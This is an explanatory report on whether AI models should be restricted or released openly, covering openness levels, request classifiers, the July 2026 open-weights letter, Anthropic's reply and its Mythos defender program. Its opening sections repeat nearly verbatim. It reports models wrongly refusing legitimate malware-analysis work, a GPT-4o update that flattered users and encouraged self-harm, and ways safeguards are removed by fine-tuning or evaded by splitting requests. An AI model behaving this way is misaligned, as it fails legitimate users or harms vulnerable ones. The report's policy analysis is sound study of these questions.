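# Whether AI should be restricted for safety, or kept open and made better at judging requests

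## What is being compared: restriction, openness and judging requests

Artificial intelligence (AI) models that answer questions and write software can help people do harm as well as good. Developers have two broad ways to deal with this, and most policies combine them. Developers can restrict a model by keeping it to themselves, letting only certain people use it, or training it so that it never learns dangerous material. Or they can keep models and information widely available and rely on safeguards that distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones.

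Someone who finds malicious software (malware) on a computer might ask a model how the malware's persistence mechanism works, meaning how it starts itself again after every reboot. A security analyst needs the answer to remove the malware, but a criminal could use the same answer to write some. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses almost exactly this question as an example and points out that the defender and the attacker type the same words. Security people call such a request dual-use.

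If the developer withholds the model, neither person gets an answer. If the developer admits only chosen users, the analyst gets an answer if their employer is on the list. A model that never learned about malware will answer both badly. If anyone can download the model, both can get an answer on their own computers, perhaps after modifying it so that it no longer refuses.

In the remaining case, a company runs the model on its own servers and something checks each request, so the outcome depends on the checker. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that its classifiers (separate models that score requests and answers and can block them) may interrupt malware analysis on its generally available models, though reviewing code and sorting security alerts remain open to everyone. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in October 2026, an analyst on a paid plan can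 apply for "Defense Access", which covers malware analysis, by showing a government photo ID and describing the work. The company aims to decide within two days, but says its safeguards may still block some of the work it approves.

### Weights, and the degrees of openness

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, describes them as the parameters that map an input, such as a question, to an output. Weights are enormously expensive to produce but not to copy. An open-weight model ("open model" for short) has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or approves, and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API).

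The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of openness. At the most closed level, no outsider can use the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo. Next are models that people can use only through a particular application (the image generator Midjourney v7), followed by models that other software can call through an API (Claude 4). At the fourth level, customers can also fine-tune the model through an API (GPT-5), which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. At the fifth, the developer releases the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek R1. Some developers also release the training data and code but restrict their use, and a few release everything without conditions.

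Most developers of "open" models release only the weights, so careful writers avoid calling these models open source. The licences may also forbid certain uses, but users may not comply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

The most important step is the release of the model's weights. Before release, a developer can still update filters, cut off a user, watch for misuse or shut the model down, as Zhang (2026) observes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. After release, the developer has none of these controls over the copies people hold.

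Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, break the difference into five properties:

- **Broader access.** Nobody needs the developer's permission. Conditions on who may download are hard to enforce, as Meta learned with its first LLaMA model in March 2023. Users still need some skill and enough computing power.
- **Customization.** Anyone can fine-tune the model, for instance for a language that large companies neglect or for medical note-taking. The same procedure removes safety training.
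- **Local use.** The model runs on the user's own hardware, so a hospital or a bank need not send confidential data to anyone. Nor need our analyst, whose malware sample may have come from a client's network.
- **No recall.** Websites can take a model down, but existing copies keep working and people can pass them on.
- **No monitoring.** The developer does not see what people ask. A commercial host that runs open models for customers does know which models they are using, and could cooperate with the developer on some oversight.

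*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to show what being unable to recall an open model means in practice. In April 2025, an update to the closed model GPT-4o proved excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI cannot do this with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

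I would not sort these properties into benefits and dangers, and neither do Kapoor and colleagues.

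## What is being compared: restriction, openness and judging requests

Artificial intelligence (AI) models that answer questions and write software can help people do harm as well as good. To limit the harm, developers can restrict a model by keeping it to themselves, letting only certain people use it, or training it so that it never learns the dangerous material. Alternatively, they can keep models and information widely available and rely on safeguards that tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. Most policies combine the two approaches.

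Someone who finds malicious software (malware) on a computer might ask a model how the malware's persistence mechanism works, meaning how the program starts itself again after every reboot. A security analyst needs the answer to remove the malware, but a criminal could use the same answer to write some. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) use almost exactly this question as their example in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, and point out that the defender and the attacker type the same words. Such requests are usually called "dual-use".

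If the developer withholds the model, neither person gets an answer. If the developer gives access only to approved users, the analyst gets an answer as long as their employer is on the list. If the model wasn't trained on material about malware, both get poor answers. If anyone can download the model, both can get an answer on their own computers, perhaps after removing the model's tendency to refuse.

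In the remaining case, a company runs the model on its own servers and checks each request, so the outcome depends on the check. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as of October 2026, an analyst on a paid plan can apply for "Defense Access", which covers malware analysis, by showing a government photo ID and describing the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns everyone else that its classifiers (separate models that score requests and answers and can block them) may interrupt such work, though anyone can still use Claude to review code and sort security alerts. The company aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, but says its safeguards may still block some approved work.

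### Weights and the degrees of openness

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, describes them as the parameters that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. They can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce but almost nothing to copy. An open-weight model, or "open model", has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or approves, and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API).

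The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of openness, from fully closed to fully open. At the first level, no outsider can use the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo. The next three levels are models that people can use only through a particular application (the image generator Midjourney v7), models that other software can call through an API (Claude 4), and models that customers can also fine-tune through an API, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples (GPT-5). At the fifth level, developers release the model's weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek R1. Some developers also release the training data and code but restrict their use, and a few release everything without conditions.

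Developers of most "open" models release only the weights, which is why careful writers avoid calling the models open source. Their licences may also forbid certain uses, though this doesn't guarantee that users will comply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

Releasing the weights is the step that matters most. Zhang (2026) observes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that before release, a developer can still update filters, cut off a user, watch for misuse or shut the whole system down. After release, it can do none of this to the copies people hold.

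*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identifies five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. Open weights broaden access because nobody has to go through the developer and conditions on who may download are hard to enforce, though users still need some skill and enough computing power. Open weights also allow customization. Anyone can fine-tune the model for medical note-taking or for a language that large companies neglect, and anyone can use the same procedure to remove its safety training. Finally, open weights allow local use, so a hospital, a bank or an analyst studying malware from a client's network can run the model on their own machines without sending confidential data to a third party.

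The other two properties are that the developer can no longer recall the model or monitor its use. Websites can remove the download page, but existing copies keep working and people can pass them on. By default, the developer never sees what people ask, though a commercial host that runs open models for its customers knows which models they use and could cooperate with the developer on some oversight.

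Two OpenAI releases, compared in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), illustrate why being able to recall a model matters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It has no such option with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

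### Four kinds of restriction

"Restriction" covers several measures that have little in common except that they apply whatever the particular request happens to be.

A developer can withhold the weights and still let the public use the model through a server. This is the mildest kind of restriction for ordinary users, but it works only if nobody steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could keep out the most capable attackers.

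Allowing only selected users goes further, because everyone else gets no access. The developer must then decide what counts as proof of good purpose, and people who do legitimate work but lack the right paperwork are excluded.

Delaying a model's release allows time for testing and for others to prepare, but the delay sometimes ends earlier than intended. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022 before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

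A developer can also leave knowledge out of a model by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model has less to reveal to anyone. Of the four restrictions, only this one still applies after somebody downloads the weights. Casper and colleagues judge the evidence for it to be favourable for whole fields of science or engineering, but poor for simple tendencies such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. It is unclear whether it can work for hacking, because offensive and defensive skills overlap so heavily that a model unable to explain persistence, for example, would fail security analysts as well as criminals.

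The idea of controlled access goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that is weak by today's standards. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, for fear that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account, describes how the larger versions followed in May, August and November, the last with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse in those nine months, though it conceded that it could not see much of what governments or skilled criminals were doing. Meanwhile, outsiders had rebuilt the model, and one group published its copy. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued more generally that instructions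 and software have no "sweet spot" at which a recipient knows enough to do good but too little to do harm. For example, Microsoft researchers had released a chatbot without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but users who found a substitute online could use it fully. Shevlane's alternative, structured access, lets people use a model at arm's length, with controls on what they do with it and controls that stop them from modifying or reproducing it to get around those limits. An early example is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API in 2020. In Shevlane's view, GPT-2 does not qualify, because its smaller versions were worse at everything and anybody could alter them.

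### Judging requests

A safeguard can instead judge each request individually. The literature has no settled name for such safeguards, so this report uses "knowledge-based control" as a working term for any safeguard that decides using the information available to it about a request's content, its context and the person asking.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that refusals should depend on content, meaning what the answer would contain, and ignore stated intentions, since anyone can type a good reason. Their experts rate how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask such things. They compare two requests about making a program start automatically,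 both similar to the malware question. The experts rate the risk as low on Windows, where this is a common need and antivirus software would probably catch abuse. They rate it as medium on a Cisco Meraki network device, where few legitimate users want this, detection is weaker and the work takes an expert.

Context is everything around the request, especially what the same user asked before. Linder and colleagues concede that their method assesses each prompt separately, so an attacker can defeat it by splitting an operation into harmless-looking pieces. They cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign in which attackers did this.

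A model may answer the same request differently depending on who is asking. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how a request for working attack code against a published software flaw is handled at two levels of access. The default model flags the chat or offers safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, the model writes the code but still declines to run it against a live website. Only the more permissive GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for a smaller group, will run it. This kind of trusted access borders on restriction. The public can use the ordinary model, and identity is one of several facts in the decision, but only selected users can use the most permissive version.

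Any judge of requests can err by serving a harmful request or by refusing a legitimate one (a wrongful refusal). Campbell and colleagues measured wrongful refusals on 2,390 legitimate prompts from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused or deflected 12.2% of the prompts overall and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. The rate was higher for prompts that mentioned authorization, with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team", than for the rest (21.8% against 11.6%). A model has some reason not to trust such phrases, because an attacker can type them too and the model has no way to check them. The models are now old, and because the test included no attackers, it cannot show how much harm the same refusals would have prevented.

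Unless the judge has more information to work with, a developer can usually let fewer harmful requests through only by blocking more legitimate ones, and vice versa. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block to be surer of catching the harmful ones, and it made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in a thousand is harmful and a judge catches 95% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it stops 950 harmful ones, lets 50 through and blocks 9,990 legitimate ones, more than ten for every harmful request it stops. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 50 can do. Linder and colleagues note that a small share of cyberattacks causes most of the damage, while the benefit to defenders is spread thinly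 over many people.

### Why the two halves come apart

Advocates of openness often propose keeping models open and making them better at judging requests, but this works only if whoever runs the model keeps the safeguards in place. A classifier is a separate program, and a person who runs the model at home can leave it switched off, a step Casper and colleagues call trivial. A refusal trained into the model is harder to remove because it is part of the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it, sometimes by accident when the user's purpose is harmless. Most attackers don't need to do this themselves, because thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards already exist. Casper and colleagues think that enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this burdensome.

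Context and identity are harder to check than content when a model is downloaded, because there is no account to verify and the user decides how much of the earlier conversation the model receives. A host can apply all these checks to an open model, but only for customers who choose to keep using that host.

So we can learn little about one half of the package from evidence about the other. A better classifier makes a hosted model safer but does not change a downloaded copy. Open weights may be a sensible choice even without a working judge, if the release adds little to the harm people could already do (its marginal risk) and helps defenders and researchers enough. Each half needs its own assessment, as does the question of whether any safeguard can last on a machine whose owner wants to remove it. The package as a whole became a subject of public debate in July 2026, when supporters of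 open weights published an open letter and Anthropic replied.

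## The July 2026 open letter for open weights and Anthropic's reply

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to release its weights on 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that in blind comparisons, developers preferred K3's code for web pages and app screens to that of every leading American model. K3 was also cheaper than competing American models. Within days Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

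Parts of the US government were again looking for ways to keep American companies from using Chinese open models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House also considered an order that would have made American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped these plans, but some of those officials had since left.

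The White House publicly backed open weights that week. Its accusation against Moonshot was that the company had copied Anthropic's Fable model by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported. Moonshot denied this, and GZERO Media noted that several researchers doubted the accusation was technically plausible.

On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, the French developer Mistral, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Linux Foundation and Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted the letter in his first post on X.

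OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, although OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean W. Ball, had warned that same month that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and Anthropic was still not among them. The signatories ask policymakers for several things but don't promise to release any weights themselves.

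### What the signatories argue

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the published text of the letter, is mostly about economics. The signatories first argue that open weights widen access, because a startup, a university or a public agency can build on an advanced model without training its own, and can keep the most expensive models for the problems that need them.

The signatories next argue that open weights increase competition. If many companies can adapt and host the same model, cloud providers, chipmakers, application developers and model developers all have to compete, and prices fall. The signatories also say customers gain control, because they can keep their data, adapt the model to their needs and move it elsewhere, so no supplier can lock them in.

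They then turn to safety, and begin with a concession. Open weights carry "real and distinct risks", they write. The original developer cannot control the weights after release, and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They nonetheless think prohibition is the wrong response, for three reasons:

- Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and answer attacks.
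- Outsiders who have the weights can examine a model's behaviour, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.
- Closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

The signatories want protections to target "real and demonstrated harms". They also defend distillation as a normal technique and would deal with unlawful copying through targeted legal and commercial rules.

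The only attackers the signatories describe in the letter are hackers. They never mention biological weapons, the risk that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed most in his reply three days later. They defend openness but say little about how to tell a harmful request from a legitimate one, beyond hoping that a broad community will develop safeguards.

The point about single points of failure had a recent example. In June, US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. The Chinese developer Zhipu launched its open model GLM-5.2 a day after Fable 5 went offline and cited the shutdown as proof that customers could not rely on American models, according to The Next Web. Nobody can shut off a downloaded model this way. But central control also lets a developer cut off an attacker or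 withdraw a bad update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and customers who choose downloaded models to avoid shutdowns lose that protection.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei's post appeared on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He writes that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He accepts the signatories' points about access and customer control, and accepts their point about competition "at least for some use cases".

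His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. This fear applies whether or not such a government publishes the weights. The worst case might be a model trained in secret and given only to the army and the security services.

His second fear is misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models that have serious alignment problems. Here he does think open models may be riskier than closed ones, wherever they come from, because it is harder to keep guardrails on them, monitor their use or recall them. But he argues that forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

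Instead he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He accepts that open models might do well on the tests, and mentions modular training as a possible way to make them safer. The testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree. He thinks this is possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

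Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails testing. If nobody may release it, testing amounts to a ban on that open model, though not on open models in general. According to Axios, Anthropic has proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration that would screen advanced models before release, which suggests that failing would have consequences.

A common test would also be harder for open models to pass. A closed model can rely on classifiers and account checks to pass, but an examiner has to assume that users of an open model will remove these safeguards and fine-tune the model. That assumption may be right, but it makes a rule for "open and closed alike" less neutral than it sounds.

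Nine days before the post, Provos (2026) objected in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* that a mandatory gate would bind law-abiding American companies while open-weight capability spread beyond its reach. Amodei argues against a ban on similar grounds, saying that it would bind the wrong people. His solution, global testing, works only if Chinese developers take part. If they don't, Provos has the stronger argument, at least for models that anyone can download from abroad.

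Masnick (2026) is harsher in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, saying that Anthropic just wants to ban everything that makes the models good. This overstates Anthropic's position, since Amodei would leave weaker open models alone. Still, if the limits on chips and distillation worked as he intends, there would be fewer strong Chinese models to download.

### Who stands to make money

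Critics of Anthropic, including the White House adviser David Sacks, said the company was using safety to protect its business. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Its income depends on customers paying for closed models, so a good free alternative threatens it directly. Amodei concedes that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but says this "has never been my goal". An unnamed source told Axios that leading labs or their allies bring the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months, but did not say which labs.

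The other side has as much at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run models, so it gains when more organisations run their own. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years developing open-weight models, according to *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. 吕 explains that Microsoft rents out computing power for open models and doesn't want to depend on one closed supplier; Meta has used free models to undercut rivals' subscriptions; and investment firms own startups that could never afford to train a large model. On 3 September, Huang announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that Nvidia would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. He promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia hardware.

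An Anthropic researcher, Julian Schrittwieser, asked when Nvidia would open CUDA, the software that ties programs to its chips, and what Microsoft's support for openness meant for Windows. *一份联名信撕裂AI圈* (钟, 2026) reports that developers replied with lists of what the two companies had already opened. Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, signed the letter, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). Amazon is the only party whose position clearly goes against a financial interest, but it also sells cloud computing and could earn money from people who run open models.

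### Do many eyes help with weights?

The signatories write that open-source software has shown transparency "can be more secure than obscurity", applying to AI the programmers' saying that given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow. Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards.

People can read source code, but nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading through the 2.8 trillion numbers that make up K3's weights. People mostly find a model's faults by running it and watching what it does, and they can do much of this without the weights. British and American government institutes published a joint evaluation of K3's hacking abilities on 23 July, four days before the weights were due, and found them well below those of other leading models.

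A bigger difference between open-source software and open models is who has a reason to install a fix. People who run Linux install security fixes because the holes endanger them. A model's willingness to help with an attack endangers other people, so someone misusing the model benefits from the flaw and has no reason to install a safer version. Even if a thousand researchers find the same weakness and the developer publishes a corrected model the next day, an attacker who kept the old one can still use it.

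The analogy works much better for faults that the user also wants to fix. A hospital that runs a model on patient notes wants to know whether the model invents treatments, and a bank wants to know whether it writes insecure code. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) collects the evidence for this kind of scrutiny. The paper came out of a Mozilla and Columbia University meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, and its authors include staff of Hugging Face, Meta and Mistral, so they were already sympathetic to open models. Their examples include Gemma Scope, a set of tools for breaking down the internal activity of Google's open Gemma models into interpretable pieces, and a method that reads and adjusts a model's internal activity, which improved results on a standard test of truthfulness by 18%. Outsiders can't do this kind of work through an ordinary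 API.

François and colleagues also give an example about judging requests. To compare safety filters fairly, a tester needs the score that each filter gives a request, because the scores are needed to measure how many harmful requests get through at each rate of wrongful refusals. Some closed services return only a verdict. With an open filter, anyone can measure the whole trade-off, and a company can then use that filter around a closed model. Openness may therefore do more to improve safeguards in general than to make a particular downloaded open model safer.

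The authors acknowledge that most closed models come with some filters, while developers who use open models must find and assemble their own from tools that often duplicate each other or don't work together. They also acknowledge that defences against attacks on AI agents are limited, and that there are few safety tests for languages other than English or for images and sound.

Even in ordinary software, the many people inspecting the code have missed many flaws. Provos recounts that Anthropic presented its Mythos Preview model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws, some of which had survived decades of scrutiny. The letter's signatories could reasonably answer that this is a reason to give more people such a model.

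### Does equal access protect both sides equally?

The signatories' argument about defenders is strongest in computer security, where it has a long history. François and colleagues quote staff at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, who wrote in 2024 that the security community generally thinks publishing security tools helps defenders more than adversaries. Part of CISA's reasoning is that adversaries will often get the tools anyway. When Hugging Face was breached in July 2026, closed American models refused to analyse the attacker's code, so GLM-5.2 was used to analyse it instead.

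This shows that defenders need capable models that will answer them. It doesn't quite show that everyone needs the weights, since a developer could also give verified defenders a closed model with fewer refusals. To reject that alternative, the signatories would have to argue that the developer will leave out too many defenders or admit them too slowly, and they don't argue this in any detail.

If a release gives attackers and defenders the same new ability on the same day, what matters is how long each side needs to use it. A model that finds a software flaw can often help write the patch, perhaps within hours, and defenders can search their own code before anyone else sees it. Installing the patch on every machine takes longer. A phone may update overnight, but a hospital scanner or a factory controller can stay vulnerable for years. Equal access probably favours large software companies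 and well-run networks, and I expect it to do much less for organisations that cannot update.

Amodei offers biology as a counterexample. He worries that sufficiently capable models may help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He points to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up covid-19 vaccines. Those vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but the first American authorisation still came in December 2020, eleven months after the virus's genome was published. Most of the world waited longer for a dose. A model might shorten vaccine design, but trials, manufacturing and delivery would still take time.

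The weak point in Amodei's argument is the phrase about widely available materials. An attacker also has to do physical work, which others can obstruct. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that defences belong at the places where attackers use a model's output, much as email scanners stop phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. They add that a model lacks the context to judge requests well, so relying on it leads to both missed attacks and wrongful refusals. In biology, for example, companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous sequences. If these checks hold, they stop even an attacker with an excellent model. Giving everyone the same model helps an attacker far more if the attacker can get round the checks or doesn't need the suppliers. Amodei treats this as a question to be tested rather than something he has shown.

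The difference in speed also matters for staged release, a compromise that many experts favour, in which a model starts out closed and becomes more available as evidence of its safety builds up. The best open models trail the closed ones by only a few months, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article from October. If defenders get a closed model first, a few months is enough time to find and patch many flaws in important software, but not to develop, test and distribute a vaccine. So a delay that makes sense for a model that can hack may achieve very little for one that can help design a virus, unless defenders use the time for something faster than vaccines, such as screening DNA orders.

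### Power, evidence and asymmetry

Some of the best arguments on the subject come from outside both camps. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, opposed licensing three years before the letter, when the leading open models were still clearly weaker than GPT-4. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. Many of the people who wrote the white paper had connections to OpenAI and Google.

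Howard starts from a premise that Amodei could accept, that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than a manufacturer can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who demands a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow, supervised service. But people inside the company can still fine-tune the full model, study it and use it to build a better one, so their lead over everyone else grows. Criminals and governments will try to steal the weights, which are easy to copy, and some will succeed. Big companies and successful thieves will then have the most powerful technology, while everybody else has only the supervised service. Howard thinks this imbalance could end in violence.

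He would instead regulate what people do with models by holding users liable for harm, requiring disclosure when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and hardening targets such as chemical laboratories. He writes that if a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, securing all such printers would be a big job, but much smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers.

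Howard's argument about power has held up better than some of his others. He thought limits on computing power were unenforceable because people could pool their gaming computers to train large models. But K3 came from a company, which ran out of computing power within days of the launch, so chips still look like a real constraint. He also says that developing a model cannot be harmful because models do nothing until somebody uses them. That is true of a model on a company's server, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to publish the weights, because publication happens before any use and cannot be undone.

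Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute likewise calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*. Amodei also fears concentrated power, but in the hands of authoritarian governments. The disagreement is partly about which concentration of power is more likely and more dangerous, and Amodei's proposed tests cannot settle that.

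*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, accepts nearly everything that critics say about the risks of open models but disagrees with them about the burden of proof. It argues that an estimate of risk includes how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and how confident anyone can be in those figures. When confidence is low, it says, governments should allow release by default and restrict a model only if the risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure will deal with it. It warns that otherwise people will have to rent their "digital plows" from a handful of companies.

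In practice this position is not far from Amodei's. If necessary, the commentator would require developers to get independent evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes, and write down their reasons for releasing. Developers would still decide whether to release.

Waiting for confident evidence is risky because some of it arrives only after a model's release, when it is too late to act on that model. Tests before release can show what a model can do, but not how many people will use it to do harm. The commentator also wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Within a year, Mythos Preview made that claim hard to defend, at least for hacking. The principle still holds, but a rule that depends on current evidence has to be updated as new evidence comes in.

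Hugging Face signed the letter, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, focuses more on who can see and use the technology than on the American economy. He told TIME that spreading AI more widely creates "more counterpowers and fewer risks", and that regulators cannot regulate something they don't understand. He has since complained that guardrails on an API make it hard for governments to find out what a closed model can do. This is a fair complaint about ordinary public access, though a developer can remove the guardrails for a government tester without publishing anything.

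Goodtech's *Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie* (2026) reported that Delangue told the UN Security Council in September 2026, two months after the breach at Hugging Face, that the danger is asymmetry. He argued for open AI in cyberdefence because closed models had failed to defend his company. Amodei also worries about an asymmetry between attackers and defenders, but the one he describes comes from how slowly people can make and distribute vaccines, and open weights would not remove it. Delangue does not insist that every developer publish everything, and Hugging Face lets developers share a model with only a chosen group, such as researchers.

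## Claude Mythos Preview: access for selected defenders only

On 7 April 2026, three and a half months before the open letter, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find security flaws in software and write working attacks on them, mostly without human help. Anthropic did not plan to offer it to the public. It began testing an alternative that the letter's signatories passed over, which is to keep a model closed and give it to defenders first. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, got access under a program called Project Glasswing, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

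Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some of the flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was on a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

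Attacks like the Linux one worried Anthropic most. A single flaw often gives an attacker very little, and combining several into a break-in used to take a specialist. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, name this skill as a main reason for the restricted release. Anthropic concedes that many public models can already find flaws in large numbers, and Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that researchers could find many of the same bugs without Mythos. So defenders outside the program lost less than the announcement suggested, but attackers could also do part of the work with public models.

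### How a defender gets access

At first, Anthropic chose the participants itself. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source, and stage practice break-ins. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits to pay for this.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose them because of the damage an attack on them could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements first, because anyone who broke into a partner's account could also use the model.

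Since 6 October, defenders can apply for Mythos models through the Cyber Verification Program, the same one that lets malware analysts work with fewer interruptions. It now has three tiers, and Anthropic is moving Glasswing members into the highest without reviewing them again for current models. An application goes roughly like this:

1. An administrator applies for the whole organisation, gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. Independent researchers apply for themselves.
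2. The organisation attests to its security controls. The lowest tier requires multi-factor login, and the upper two also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls.
3. For the middle tier, Anthropic wants evidence of past work. A testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm that has neither must be at least a year old, have two certified testers and supply something like a client reference. For the top tier, the US government takes part in the review.
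4. After approval, administrators choose which staff get access.

After approving users, Anthropic keeps data on how they use the model so that it can look for misuse. By default, people review what its automated systems flag. Only this monitoring can show what users do after they pass identity checks, and it is weaker for organisations that are exempt from data retention. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. Members need separate permission to do security work for clients, and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time.

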